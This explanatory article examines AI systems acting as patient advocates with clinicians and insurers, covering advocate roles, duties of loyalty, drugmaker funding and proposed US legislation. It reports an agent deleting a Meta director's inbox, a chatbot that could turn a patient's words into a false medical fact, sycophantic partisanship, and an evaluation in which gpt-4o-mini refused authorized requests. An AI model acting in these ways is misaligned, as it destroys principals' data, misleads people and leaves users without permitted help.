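# AI advocates for patients and their conflicts with clinicians and insurers

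## What it means for an AI to act for a patient

People who are ill often have help dealing with doctors and insurers, such as a spouse who takes notes at the appointment or a professional who contests the bill. AI systems now do some of this work. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude explain test results and draft letters. AI agents, which can also operate software, can send the letters and fill in forms. An AI advocate is an AI system that speaks or acts for a patient in dealings with clinicians, insurers or other institutions. The patient is its principal, the person it acts for.

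Suppose that Dana, a teacher, has migraines about twelve days a month. One preventive drug didn't work, and she has been taking a second for five weeks. She asks her chatbot what else exists, and it describes a newer and much more expensive class of injections. At her request, it messages her neurologist to ask for one. He replies that he would rather she finished the trial of her current drug, because drugs like it usually need about two months before anyone can tell whether they work. When she presses him, he sends the request to her insurer but notes his reservation in her record. The insurer refuses to pay because its rules require two failed drugs and her record shows only one. Dana, who has given the chatbot access to her email and her insurance account, tells it to "fight this for me."

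Dana is a hypothetical patient whose two disputes are linked. Her neurologist's reservation is the insurer's best evidence, and an appeal that called the second drug a failure would contradict her own doctor's notes. Real patients may face only one of the two disputes. Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disorder, had his kidney specialist's support when his insurer refused to cover a drug, but the specialist's letter didn't change the decision. Kaplan then had ChatGPT compile a five-page digest of the published evidence, and the drug was approved in third-party arbitration, according to OpenAI's *Beating the paperwork that stands between patients and care* (2026), a company's account of its own product. A patient of the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy was at odds with his doctor rather than his insurer. He was due for surgery on bladder stones and an obstructed prostate when he found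 another procedure while researching with AI. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) reports that the procedure would have left some of his underlying problems untreated and that Ramaswamy would never have recommended it.

### Four roles

Whether Dana's chatbot should do as she says depends partly on which of four roles it has.

| Role | What the AI may do | What stays with the patient |
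|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Inform the patient: explain, compare options, draft text for her to use | All contact with anyone else |
| Messenger | Report the patient's words to someone else, adding nothing | What to say |
| Advocate | Argue and act for the patient: choose arguments, answer objections, file appeals | The goal, and which steps and disclosures to permit |
| Surrogate | Decide for the patient | Nothing, in the matter it decides |

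In the Miami Herald's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results*, Claude only advised the couple disputing a bill. A collections agency wanted $22,604 from Jackie Davalos for an emergency room visit. Her partner, Walter Kerr, uploaded her records to Claude and asked what recourse they had. He then wrote to the hospital's executives himself, using many of the chatbot's arguments, and the hospital waived the bill. Ariel Levinson-Waldman, who heads a legal aid center in Washington, later reviewed a summary of the dispute and found that Claude was wrong about the debt and insurance laws it cited. Some of the duties it claimed the hospital had neglected fall on insurers or outside debt collectors. The hospital acknowledged a clerical error, so the legal arguments may not be why it waived the bill. An AI adviser's mistakes can still reach a hospital in a letter a person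 sends, though that person has had a chance to catch them.

The messenger's nearest human counterpart is the interpreter, who is supposed to convey a meaning without changing it. An advocate has more latitude. *How AI Helped a Woman Overcome Health Insurance Company Gridlock* describes a woman who spent 30 minutes telling Claimable, a company that uses AI to contest insurance denials, about her arthritis and failed treatments. Within a day, Claimable had filed an appeal. It accused her insurer of breaking its own guidelines, pointed out that she was entitled to a decision within 72 hours, and sent copies of the letter to the insurer's executives and regulators. Those were tactical choices, and sending the copies disclosed her illness to more people.

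In medicine, a surrogate is a person entitled to make decisions for a patient who cannot, such as a husband whose wife is unconscious. The law limits who may be a surrogate, but an AI can end up acting as one without anyone appointing it.

Dana's chatbot could take on all four roles in one conversation. It is an adviser when it describes the injections and a messenger when it passes her request to the neurologist. After she says "Fight this for me," it becomes an advocate and files an appeal. The insurer might respond by offering to cover a third, cheaper pill. If the chatbot takes "fight this" to mean "get me treated" and accepts, it makes a treatment decision for Dana even though she was fully able to make it herself.

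A chatbot relaying a patient's message can begin to argue just by choosing a different verb. If Dana says the second drug "isn't doing much" and the chatbot writes to the neurologist that it "has failed", the chatbot has also altered a medical fact. Such slips matter more when the software can act. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions a reported incident with OpenClaw, a program through which an AI model can operate its owner's accounts. An OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, and the company reopened its investigation. The dispute may have had nothing to do with health, and the owner may have been happy with the outcome. Another OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, presumably against the director's wishes.

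### The other parties

Dana's neurologist wants her to get better, but he uses his own judgment about how, and he has limited time to explain it. Some doctors find it exasperating when patients check their advice with AI. Jason Goldman, a Florida internist featured in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, has had patients cite chatbot conversations as grounds for stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication. His reaction is "Then why are you here?" when patients answer his recommendations by saying they will ask AI.

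The New York Times' *Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026) describes Patty Costello, who had been ill for more than a decade and had seen numerous doctors when ChatGPT gave her a list of nine possible diagnoses. She took one of them, an immune disorder, to an allergist, who confirmed it, and she says she is about 80 percent better with medication. Her experience is not typical. In a study from February 2026, people without medical training who used a chatbot to work through written scenarios reached the right answers less than half the time. A doctor's doubt may therefore protect a patient or keep her from getting the help she needs, and an AI may not be able to tell which from the conversation alone.

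Hospitals and clinics want to be paid, to spare their staff, and to keep control of their own systems. The American Hospital Association has alerted its members that patients are using AI to dispute bills. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients' agents to start booking appointments and says health systems can either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). Zocdoc, a booking service, has invited AI agents in, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" in an industry still wary of them (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

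An AI agent that talks to patients may work for someone else. Amazon now sells clinics and health systems an agent that answers patients' phone calls by itself. Those customers told Amazon that up to 60 percent of the calls are about routine matters like appointments and refills. Kayser (2026) calls the agent "patient-facing" in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, but its principal is the clinic, so a patient who called to contest a charge would be talking to the clinic's representative.

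Insurers want to limit their spending and avoid paying for treatment that does little good. Those aims can conflict directly with a patient's. Bryan Kopsick had controlled his Crohn's disease, a painful bowel inflammation, with the same drug since he was 12. The drug costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. When his insurance changed in January 2026, his new insurer, UnitedHealthcare, wanted him to try cheaper alternatives, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). Insurers call this kind of requirement step therapy, and Dana's two-drug rule is an example.

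A family usually wants what the patient wants, but it also has its own interests. Kerr and Davalos were hoping to buy a home together, and her debt threatened that plan. So Kerr, who was helping her and doing the typing, also had something to lose.

The provider of the AI, the company that builds the system or offers it to patients, also has its own interests. It wants users and revenue, and it wants to avoid lawsuits. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) notes that OpenAI has had several lawsuits over its chatbot in 2026, including one from the family of a woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication. A provider may also have customers on both sides of a dispute. By OpenAI's own count, Americans send ChatGPT nearly 2 million messages a week about insurance claims, billing and eligibility. OpenAI is also working with CVS Health and Cigna, which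 own large health insurers, to test agents that operate office software. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) lists prior authorization among the tasks for such agents. This arrangement gives a patient a reason to ask about the duty of loyalty, the obligation to act in the principal's interest, although it doesn't prove that ChatGPT would favor an insurer.

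### How an American insurance claim runs

Before many expensive treatments, the doctor's office asks the insurer for approval, called prior authorization. The insurer checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the treatment meets the plan's test of medical necessity, a requirement for payment. A refusal at this point is a prior authorization denial, which is what Dana has received. If a treatment goes ahead, the hospital or doctor then sends the insurer a claim for payment. The insurer can still refuse, and this claim denial may leave the patient with a bill for care she has already had.

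Either way, most patients can make an internal appeal, a request that the insurer reconsider. If the insurer still refuses, the patient may be able to request an external review, in which an independent body examines the case and the insurer must accept its decision.

Federal rules limit external review to denials based on medical necessity. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* cites a study in which these made up 5 percent of all denials. Most of the rest were for administrative problems, excluded services, missing referrals or authorizations, or reasons the insurer did not specify. Dana's access to external review may depend on whether her insurer's two-drug rule counts as a medical judgment or a term of her plan.

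In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, 21 percent said they or a family member had been denied doctor-recommended care in the past year. Thirteen percent reported a prior authorization denial and 8 percent a claim denial. Only about half of those affected appealed. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact.

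An AI adviser may send a patient to the wrong office, because the right one depends on details the patient may not think to mention. Michelle Maziar, another of the patients in the Miami Herald's article, asked ChatGPT how to recover $3,140 that her insurer owed her, and it suggested her state's insurance commissioner. The commissioner could not have helped her, because her former employer, the city of Atlanta, is self-insured. It pays its workers' medical claims out of its own funds and uses an insurance company to run the plan. A professional patient advocate who read the exchange agreed with much of the advice, but noticed that ChatGPT had never asked who oversaw the plan.

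Publicly funded systems produce different conflicts. Medicare, the US federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing AI in prior authorization for several services. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials defend the trial as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients complain of red tape. In England, most National Health Service patients never file a claim. A national body decides which new drugs the service must fund, and a patient who falls outside the criteria needs a doctor to apply for exceptional funding. An AI advocate there would work more on referrals and waiting lists, and would depend even more on the doctor's goodwill.

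### How many patients use AI, and for what

About a third of American adults consult AI about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 percent had used it for health information or advice in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80 percent) or used a search engine (68 percent). In a later KFF poll, 29 percent said they use chatbots for health at least monthly. The Pew Research Center asked different questions in a June survey of 3,488 adults and found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

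In the KFF poll, 65 percent of users said wanting a quick answer was a major reason for using AI. Some used it in place of a doctor they could not get. Nineteen percent said the cost of seeing a doctor was a major reason, as did 32 percent of users with household incomes below $40,000. Yet poorer people, who have the most to gain from a free advocate, have so far been less likely than richer people to use chatbots for health, 28 percent compared with 48 percent in Pew's survey.

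Nearly all of these figures are about people asking an AI for information. People told KFF that they looked up symptoms, had test results explained or compared treatments, and Pew's eight reasons are similar. The closest either survey comes to measuring delegation is KFF's finding that 41 percent of users, or 13 percent of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Uploading a record is a step toward letting an AI act on it, but it is still a way of asking a question.

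Pew's questions about attitudes bear more directly on acting for a patient, though most concern AI used by clinics and insurers. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a report on the same June survey, found that 78 percent were open to AI translating for a patient, which is a messenger's job, and 26 percent would let it do so with no human review. Only 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part in those decisions. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. Forty-seven percent told Pasquini and colleagues that AI would make the bond between patients and doctors worse, and 10 percent said it would make it better.

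Someone who objects to an insurer's AI denying claims might still be glad to have her own AI contest the denial, but neither KFF nor Pew asked about patients using AI this way. The closest figure comes from Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 adults in which 62.9 percent would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Dana could share that view and still want her chatbot to write the appeal.

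## Loyalty to the patient and what threatens it

When Dana tells her chatbot to "fight this for me," she trusts it to put her interests ahead of other people's, including those of the company that runs it. The duty to do so is called the duty of loyalty, and it also forbids profiting at her expense. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, and trustees to the people whose money they manage. Both are fiduciaries, which means they hold power over someone else's affairs and owe that person loyalty and care.

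### Obedience, competence and partisanship

Loyalty differs from obedience. Suppose Dana tells the chatbot to write that her second drug has failed. An obedient agent would write it, but a loyal one would first warn her that her neurologist's notes contradict the claim and that the insurer can read them. Whether the agent may send a false statement if she insists is a question of honesty that loyalty to her doesn't settle.

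Loyalty is separate from competence, which lawyers call the duty of care. Claude gave poor advice when it cited the wrong laws in Walter Kerr's dispute with a hospital, but the advice was not disloyal, because Claude's maker had nothing obvious to gain from the mistakes. An advocate could also be competent but disloyal, for example if it wrote excellent appeals only for drugs whose makers pay it.

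A loyal advocate sometimes has to tell Dana that her neurologist has a point, since a few more weeks on her current pill might show that she doesn't need the injections. A chatbot that took her side in every argument would be partisan and sycophantic, and it would also be disloyal if its maker tolerated the flattery because it kept her subscribed.

### The argument for a duty of loyalty

The case for requiring loyalty of AI companies has five steps:

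1. A patient who uses an AI advocate hands over power and private facts.
2. She can't see, or can't judge, much of what it does with them.
3. The provider's interests can diverge from hers.
4. Relationships with these features carry a duty of loyalty.
5. So the providers of AI advocates owe patients that duty.

Dana has handed over power by letting her chatbot read her email and act in her insurance account. Someone who only asks what a test result means still makes every decision herself, but she gives up private facts, perhaps more than she realizes. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that an agent with access to several accounts can infer things its user never disclosed, such as cognitive decline or financial distress.

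An AI advocate is easier to check than a human one in one respect, because the patient can read everything it writes. But the patient may not be able to tell whether what it writes is correct. Kerr read Claude's arguments before he used them, and only the head of a legal aid center noticed that the law was wrong. Omissions are even harder to catch. If an agent considered four treatments and mentioned three, the patient could not learn about the fourth from its letters.

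Genasci Smith and colleagues use a shopping example as evidence that a company's interests can diverge from its users'. Amazon's agent can buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, but Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products, or its advertisers', against the alternatives. The example shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but not that it has done so, and the brief contains no case of an AI steering a patient. The argument doesn't need one, because loyalty rules are preventive. For example, a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's confidential information breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. Patients might abandon a disloyal product, but they would first have to find out that it was disloyal.

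The fourth step is the weakest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) quotes a legal definition under which fiduciary duties arise when one party "is in a position to take advantage of the other party." That would cover car mechanics, who know more than their customers and can earn more by recommending needless repairs. Yet courts normally apply contract and consumer-protection law to mechanics rather than treating them as fiduciaries. Lawyers and trustees, unlike mechanics, use their own discretion to act for someone in that person's dealings with others.

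The argument still holds if its fourth step covers only relationships of that kind. It applies less clearly to AI advisers because, unlike AI advocates, they don't have that discretion. Even for advocates, the conclusion is about what the law ought to require and leaves open whether the law already requires it.

### Why the duty would fall on companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries. A developer trains the underlying model, and a deployer offers the agent to users, so a startup that built an appeals service on another company's model would be a deployer. The brief proposes at least four obligations, which would apply roughly as follows in Dana's case.

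| Obligation of the company | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | She learns that the maker of the injections pays the company |
| Don't let the agent steer users toward the company's products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests | The agent tells her about a cheaper pill even though a partner sells the injections |
| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more | Her records support her appeal and nothing else |
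| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | The agent asks her before accepting the insurer's offer of a third pill |

The word "materially" leaves a gap in the rule against steering. An agent that favored a sponsored drug over an equally good rival might not breach the rule, so the patient's only protection would be disclosure. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves consider disclosure inadequate. It helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn.

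The obligations fall on companies because software is not a legal person. A court couldn't enforce a duty against a chatbot, and a chatbot has no money to pay a judgment.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think that agency law, which governs people who act for others, probably doesn't already impose the duty. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so Dana's chatbot is not her agent in the legal sense. The company behind it is unlikely to be her agent either, because agency requires the principal to have direct control over what the agent does, and Dana has no such control over the company. Congress or a regulator would therefore have to impose the duty, and could use agency law as a template.

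The brief's model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Under this approach, a company would owe Dana loyalty while its agent handled her appeal, but not when it set the price of her subscription. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders. Their proposal covers only agents that act with delegated authority, and most patients who use AI still only ask it questions.

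### Is a chatbot just a tool?

Erickson's proposal would cover those patients too, because it bases the duty on how a chatbot presents itself. A system that talks like a trusted adviser, and seems attentive and understanding, takes on an adviser's responsibilities. It should consider the user's best interests and protect her privacy. If it has a conflict of interest, it should disclose the conflict, eliminate it or decline to answer. Erickson suggests requiring disclosure when a reasonable person would consider the AI compromised by its owners, funding or political incentives. The company also shouldn't try to maximize the time users spend with the chatbot if that harms them.

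One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and tools don't owe anyone loyalty. Erickson replies that a chatbot differs from other tools because it guides people in every part of their lives and imitates a human relationship. In any case, the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

The stronger reply is that if a humanlike manner creates the duty, a company could avoid the duty by making its product colder. An agent with no personality could still file Dana's appeal, and would have more power over her than a friendly chatbot that only chats. Delegated authority, the test Genasci Smith and colleagues use, suits AI advocates better, while Erickson's test is more useful for AI advisers, whose influence depends on the user's trust.

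Another objection is that a loyal AI would become paternalistic. If it must serve the user's best interests, it might refuse to do what she wants. In Erickson's example, someone asks for advice on vapes and the AI refuses because vaping is unhealthy. The reply is that a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. It can warn the user, still give her the information, and refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal ones. To decide which requests to refuse, it might consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. Erickson admits that these judgments will be difficult.

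The objection is less serious if loyalty only forbids a company from profiting at Dana's expense, because that rule gives the chatbot no reason to overrule her. The risk of paternalism comes from the broader requirement to serve her best interests, because someone has to decide what those are. If Dana still wants the injections after hearing why her neurologist would wait, a loyal advocate can argue for them even if it disagrees with her.

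### A test of loyal behavior

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, sets aside the question of whether AI companies are fiduciaries. A company can instead promise specific behavior in a contract, such as never letting a seller's commission influence a recommendation without telling the user. Researchers can then test whether its agent behaves that way.

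Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such promises. All four make users bear the risk of relying on the AI's answers, and paying for a premium plan generally doesn't change this. Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm might lose the legal privilege that protects its communications with clients. Greenwood concludes that the AI companies' position is a market choice. That also weakens another objection Erickson discusses, that fiduciary duties would be unworkable for AI.

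For the test, Greenwood gave two documents to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One was a contract listing the model's duties, and the other set out what the user had authorized, including a $200 limit on each purchase and a list of approved sellers. The model then responded to 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses. Seven automated scorers checked for specific behaviors, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should have done.

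The model passed all 7 business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In all seven failures, it refused a request it had the authority to fulfill. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific sellers, and it gave a similar answer to a user who wanted a restaurant recommendation. At least one failure is debatable, because the model refused to produce a credit report on a man named John Doe, citing his privacy. Greenwood thinks the contract's cautionary language made the model treat any uncertainty as a reason to refuse.

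If a patient named Dana had authorized her AI agent to send messages, but it refused to look up her appeal deadline because she hadn't mentioned deadlines, she might miss the deadline. The refusal would protect the company behind the agent from complaints about overreach, but it would leave Dana without an advocate.

Greenwood's results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, which are central to loyalty. Only three scenarios presented a conflict that the scorer could assess. The model passed all three, but in one, a request for a television, it didn't explicitly disclose affiliate relationships as it was supposed to. Another scenario was meant to test whether the model would admit to a 5 percent referral commission from a software company, but the model refused to help the user sign up for anything, so the commission never came up.

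The worked examples come from shopping and business, not medicine, and models far more capable than gpt-4o-mini are now available. Greenwood also acknowledges that the test can't show whether a company's training of its model would override the contract. The 82.5 percent pass rate on consumer scenarios is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI advocate would stay loyal to a patient when its provider stood to gain from disloyalty.

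### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would make duties like these mandatory for some agents. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) began as a discussion draft in June. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it, and the committee appears to have taken no action since.

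The bill would require large online platforms to let people use AI agents of their choice. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* traces this idea to earlier portability rules, such as those that let people keep their phone number when they change carriers. In return for access, companies offering agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and ensure their agents meet certain duties.

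Under the June draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. It may use the user's data only as its task requires, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. The user can't waive any of these duties, even by consenting. The FTC could remove a company from the register for violations and seek fines calculated per affected user.

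Two parts of the draft would be awkward in medicine. The first is the ban on self-dealing, which covers actions that "benefit the custodial user agent," the draft's term for the software. A kickback would benefit the company behind the software. A court might well read the ban to include the company, though the draft doesn't say so. The second is the rule for companies, which requires them to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply and holds them responsible for a pattern of violations.

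The ban on foreseeable harm causes a different problem, since most drugs have foreseeable side effects. Read literally, it might stop an agent from helping Dana get a drug whose risks she accepts, and she couldn't waive the protection. Warner presumably doesn't intend this. The draft lets the FTC write special terms for particular commercial settings, which could help.

More fundamentally, the bill probably doesn't cover insurers or hospitals. The draft defines a large online platform as one that has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month and belongs to a "consumer-facing communications, retail, or information services provider." Its examples are social media, electronic commerce, personal finance and AI services. A lawyer might argue that an insurer's website is an information service, but only the largest insurers could have enough customers, and a hospital would fall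 far short. In a one-page summary, Senator Mark Warner (2026) gives access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards as examples of the kind that calls for "fiduciary-like" behavior. The draft also creates a working group of federal agencies on fraud and mistakes by AI agents, but the group doesn't include the Department of Health and Human Services.

The draft bill's duties, like its access provisions, cover only agents that a user authorizes to deal with a large online platform. Dana's chatbot might qualify because it uses her email account. A service that took her denial letter and faxed an appeal to her insurer probably wouldn't, so it wouldn't owe her the bill's duties even if it wrote the same appeal.

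### When a drugmaker pays for the appeal

Claimable, the company that filed an arthritis patient's appeal within a day, has customers besides patients. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that Claimable has signed four deals with drugmakers to appeal for patients whose treatments insurers have denied. An early investor doubted that selling directly to consumers could sustain the business. In a press release, Claimable also promotes its services to drugmakers and health systems. The services include software that compares patients' reported reactions to drugs with federal data on side effects.

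Whether such a deal threatens loyalty depends on its terms, and these deals don't prove that Claimable has misled anyone. Suppose the maker of Dana's injections pays a company to appeal on her behalf, at no charge to her. As long as she wants the injections and has good grounds for them, her interests and the drugmaker's are largely the same. The arrangement could also help people who would otherwise have no advocate.

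Dana's interests and the drugmaker's could diverge at several points. Before the appeal, Dana might do better to finish the trial of her current drug, as her neurologist suggested. During it, the insurer might offer to cover a rival company's injection immediately. Afterwards, she might have side effects and want to stop. In each case, the drugmaker gains if she keeps pursuing or taking its product. A company that gets paid for every approval has a strong reason to encourage her. A flat fee weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since the drugmaker can decline to renew the contract.

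Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal would require the company to tell Dana about the payment and forbid it from steering her in ways that materially harm her interests. Warner's bill might have a similar effect. According to his summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), agents could potentially earn money from affiliate links if they don't put their own interests above the user's. A drugmaker's payment resembles an affiliate commission, so neither proposal would clearly prohibit the payment.

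The funding seems acceptable if the company's job is narrow. It could contest the denial of a drug that a doctor has prescribed and the patient has chosen, tell her who is paying, and bring her every offer from the insurer. It shouldn't also advise her on which drug to take. Dana's chatbot would fail this test if a drugmaker funded it, because it told her about the injections and then argued for them in the same conversation.

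AI advocates can get money from sources other than drugmakers. PYMNTS describes Counterforce Health, a nonprofit that writes customized appeal letters for free. Nonprofits have funders too, so a patient could reasonably ask the same questions about it.

### When the provider wants the records

To write Dana's appeal, the chatbot needs her medical records. Its provider could also use them to train its next model or to choose advertisements for her. Genasci Smith and colleagues would prohibit both uses without her informed consent. Their rule would cover every later use of the information, and if it follows the agency law they cite, Dana wouldn't have to show that a use had harmed her.

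Advertising is the more direct threat to loyalty. If Dana asked about treatments and saw an advertisement for the injections beside the answer, the company would be selling access to a decision she had asked it to help with. Warner's summary suggests that agents could carry contextual advertising, which doesn't rely on tracking or profiling users. An advertisement for a migraine drug, shown to someone asking about migraines, might seem to fit that description, but the draft bans any use of the user's data for advertising, and what Dana types about her migraines is arguably her data. It isn't clear which reading would prevail.

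Companies that gave up advertising would need other income. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push them toward subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Subscriptions would make the patient the paying customer, but people on low incomes might not be able to afford them. Sponsorship could bring back the conflict of interest that arises when a drugmaker pays.

Training on Dana's records is less of a conflict. A model that learned from thousands of denials might write better appeals for later patients, and she might be happy to contribute. But the training wouldn't help her own appeal, and she would be taking a privacy risk for the company's benefit. The company could ask for her consent, but Genasci Smith and colleagues' criticism of disclosure also applies to consent, because a person with a migraine and a deadline is unlikely to study a data policy. Her consent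 would mean more if the company waited until it had sent the appeal, asked about training separately, and gave her the same service whatever she answered.

Warner's draft is stricter than this. It doesn't mention training, but it bans any "secondary commercial purpose," which would probably include building a better product to sell. Because users can't waive the ban, Dana couldn't choose to let the company train on her records. That seems too strict for training, which doesn't affect her own treatment. The ban is easier to justify for advertising, because a patient who agrees to see drug advertisements can't easily tell how much they influenced her choice.

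## What human patient advocates do and how well it works

Human patient advocates also need someone to pay them. In 1974, the legal scholars George Annas and Joseph Healey proposed "patient rights advocates" who would work in hospitals but be loyal only to patients. They conceded that funding them would be hard, and Heidi Kummer writes in *The Evolution of Patient Advocacy* (2025) that funding is still a serious problem for the field. Many people who call themselves patient advocates now work for hospitals, drug companies or employers' benefit programs.

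### Who pays them and what they can do

| Advocate | Who usually pays | What the advocate can do about a clinician's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient representative | The hospital | Arrange a meeting or open a formal grievance |
| Nurse | The hospital or clinic | Question an order, take it to a supervisor, or refuse to carry it out |
| Patient navigator | A hospital, clinic, charity or research grant | Help the patient ask questions or see someone else |
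| Independent advocate | The patient or family | Check the records, find a second opinion, and argue with anyone the client chooses |
| Long-term care ombudsman (US) | Federal and state governments | Investigate a nursing home resident's complaint and take it to managers, regulators or a court |
| State consumer assistance program (US) | State governments, with some federal money | Help appeal an insurer's decision, but not a doctor's |
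| Independent Mental Capacity Advocate (England) | Local government | Seek a second medical opinion and formally challenge the decision |

None of these advocates can overrule a doctor. They differ mainly in where they can take a disagreement. A hospital's patient representative can go to the head of a department, but the hospital is then deciding a dispute about its own care. Kummer calls these offices a "blend of risk management and public relations." She works for the Patient Advocate Certification Board, which certifies many independent advocates, so she has a stake in the comparison.

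Kummer's own example shows what an independent advocate can do. In July 2020, Christine O., a 46-year-old autism counselor in Florida, lost the use of her arms and legs. A hospital diagnosed inflammation of the spinal cord, treated her with little success, and discharged her to a rehabilitation facility. Her insurer wanted to stop paying for the facility and move her to a nursing home. Her family in Massachusetts thought the hospital hadn't investigated her illness properly and turned to a professional advocate.

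The advocate found major discrepancies in Christine's records and agreed with the family that Christine needed another hospital, but the doctor at the rehabilitation facility refused to transfer her. The advocate had to overcome his resistance, keep the insurer paying in the meantime, and find a specialist in Boston who would admit her directly. Christine flew to Boston on July 31. Scans there showed no clear disease of the spinal cord, which made the Florida diagnosis less likely.

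Christine's advocate contested a doctor's decision and an insurer's at the same time, much as Dana's chatbot would. The case shows that a persistent outsider can get a patient a second look, but a single case can't establish how often this happens or how often the first doctor was right.

Ombudsmen and consumer assistance programs get their authority from statutes. Federal law gives ombudsmen access to nursing homes and their residents, and prohibits the homes from retaliating against people who complain. An ombudsman who thinks a doctor is oversedating a resident can't change the prescription, but can ask for a review or alert the state's inspectors. Consumer assistance programs explain people's insurance rights and help them appeal insurers' decisions. If a patient's doctor doesn't support the disputed treatment, the program has to find other evidence or advise the patient to go back to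 the doctor.

England's Independent Mental Capacity Advocates (IMCAs) speak for people who can't make a particular decision and have no family or friends whom it would be appropriate to consult. Doctors must involve an IMCA when such a person faces a decision about serious medical treatment, according to SCIE, a British social care charity. Serious treatment includes cases where the benefits and burdens of the only proposed treatment are finely balanced.

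The IMCA tries to find out what the patient would want, considers alternatives, and checks how the doctors are reaching their decision. *Making decisions*, the official guide to the service, lists IMCAs' skill at helping people who have trouble communicating among the service's benefits. The doctors have to take the IMCA's findings into account, but they make the decision, and an IMCA who disagrees can challenge it. According to guidance from FICM, the professional body for intensive care doctors, a dispute about a patient's best interests may go to the Court of Protection, which is independent of the hospital, if discussion and second opinions don't settle it.

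### What advocates' codes of ethics require

Applicants for the Patient Advocate Certification Board's credential must accept NAHAC's *Code of Ethics for Patient & Health Care Advocates* (2022), which the board issued jointly with two associations of advocates. Three of its rules matter most for an AI advocate.

Advocates may not recommend a specific treatment or give a clinical opinion, even if they are trained as doctors or nurses. But they should try to give clients all the information they need to decide, including the alternatives and their risks. Dana's advocate could tell her that the injections exist and that her neurologist wants to wait, but couldn't tell her which course is better.

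In practice, it is hard to advocate for a patient without giving clinical opinions. Christine's advocate agreed with her family that her diagnostic work-up was inadequate, which sounds a lot like a clinical opinion. Without that opinion, the advocate would have had little reason to fight for another work-up. A chatbot gives a clinical opinion whenever it says which treatment it would choose, and many people consult chatbots because they will answer that question.

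**Conflicts of interest.** Advocates must disclose conflicts, including their other jobs, their financial ties to health businesses, and their spouses' contracts. They may not take payment for referrals, earn commissions on products they steer clients toward, or run outside companies' paid advertisements on their websites. These bans make the rules stricter than the proposals for AI agents that rely mainly on disclosure. A company that suggested a drug to Dana and took money from the drug's maker would probably break the rules even if it told her about the payment.

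The code still allows advocates to work for hospitals, whose interests may conflict with the patient's. The older *Patient Navigator code of ethics* (2015) gives navigators a special responsibility to tell clients about conflicts arising from their conditions of employment.

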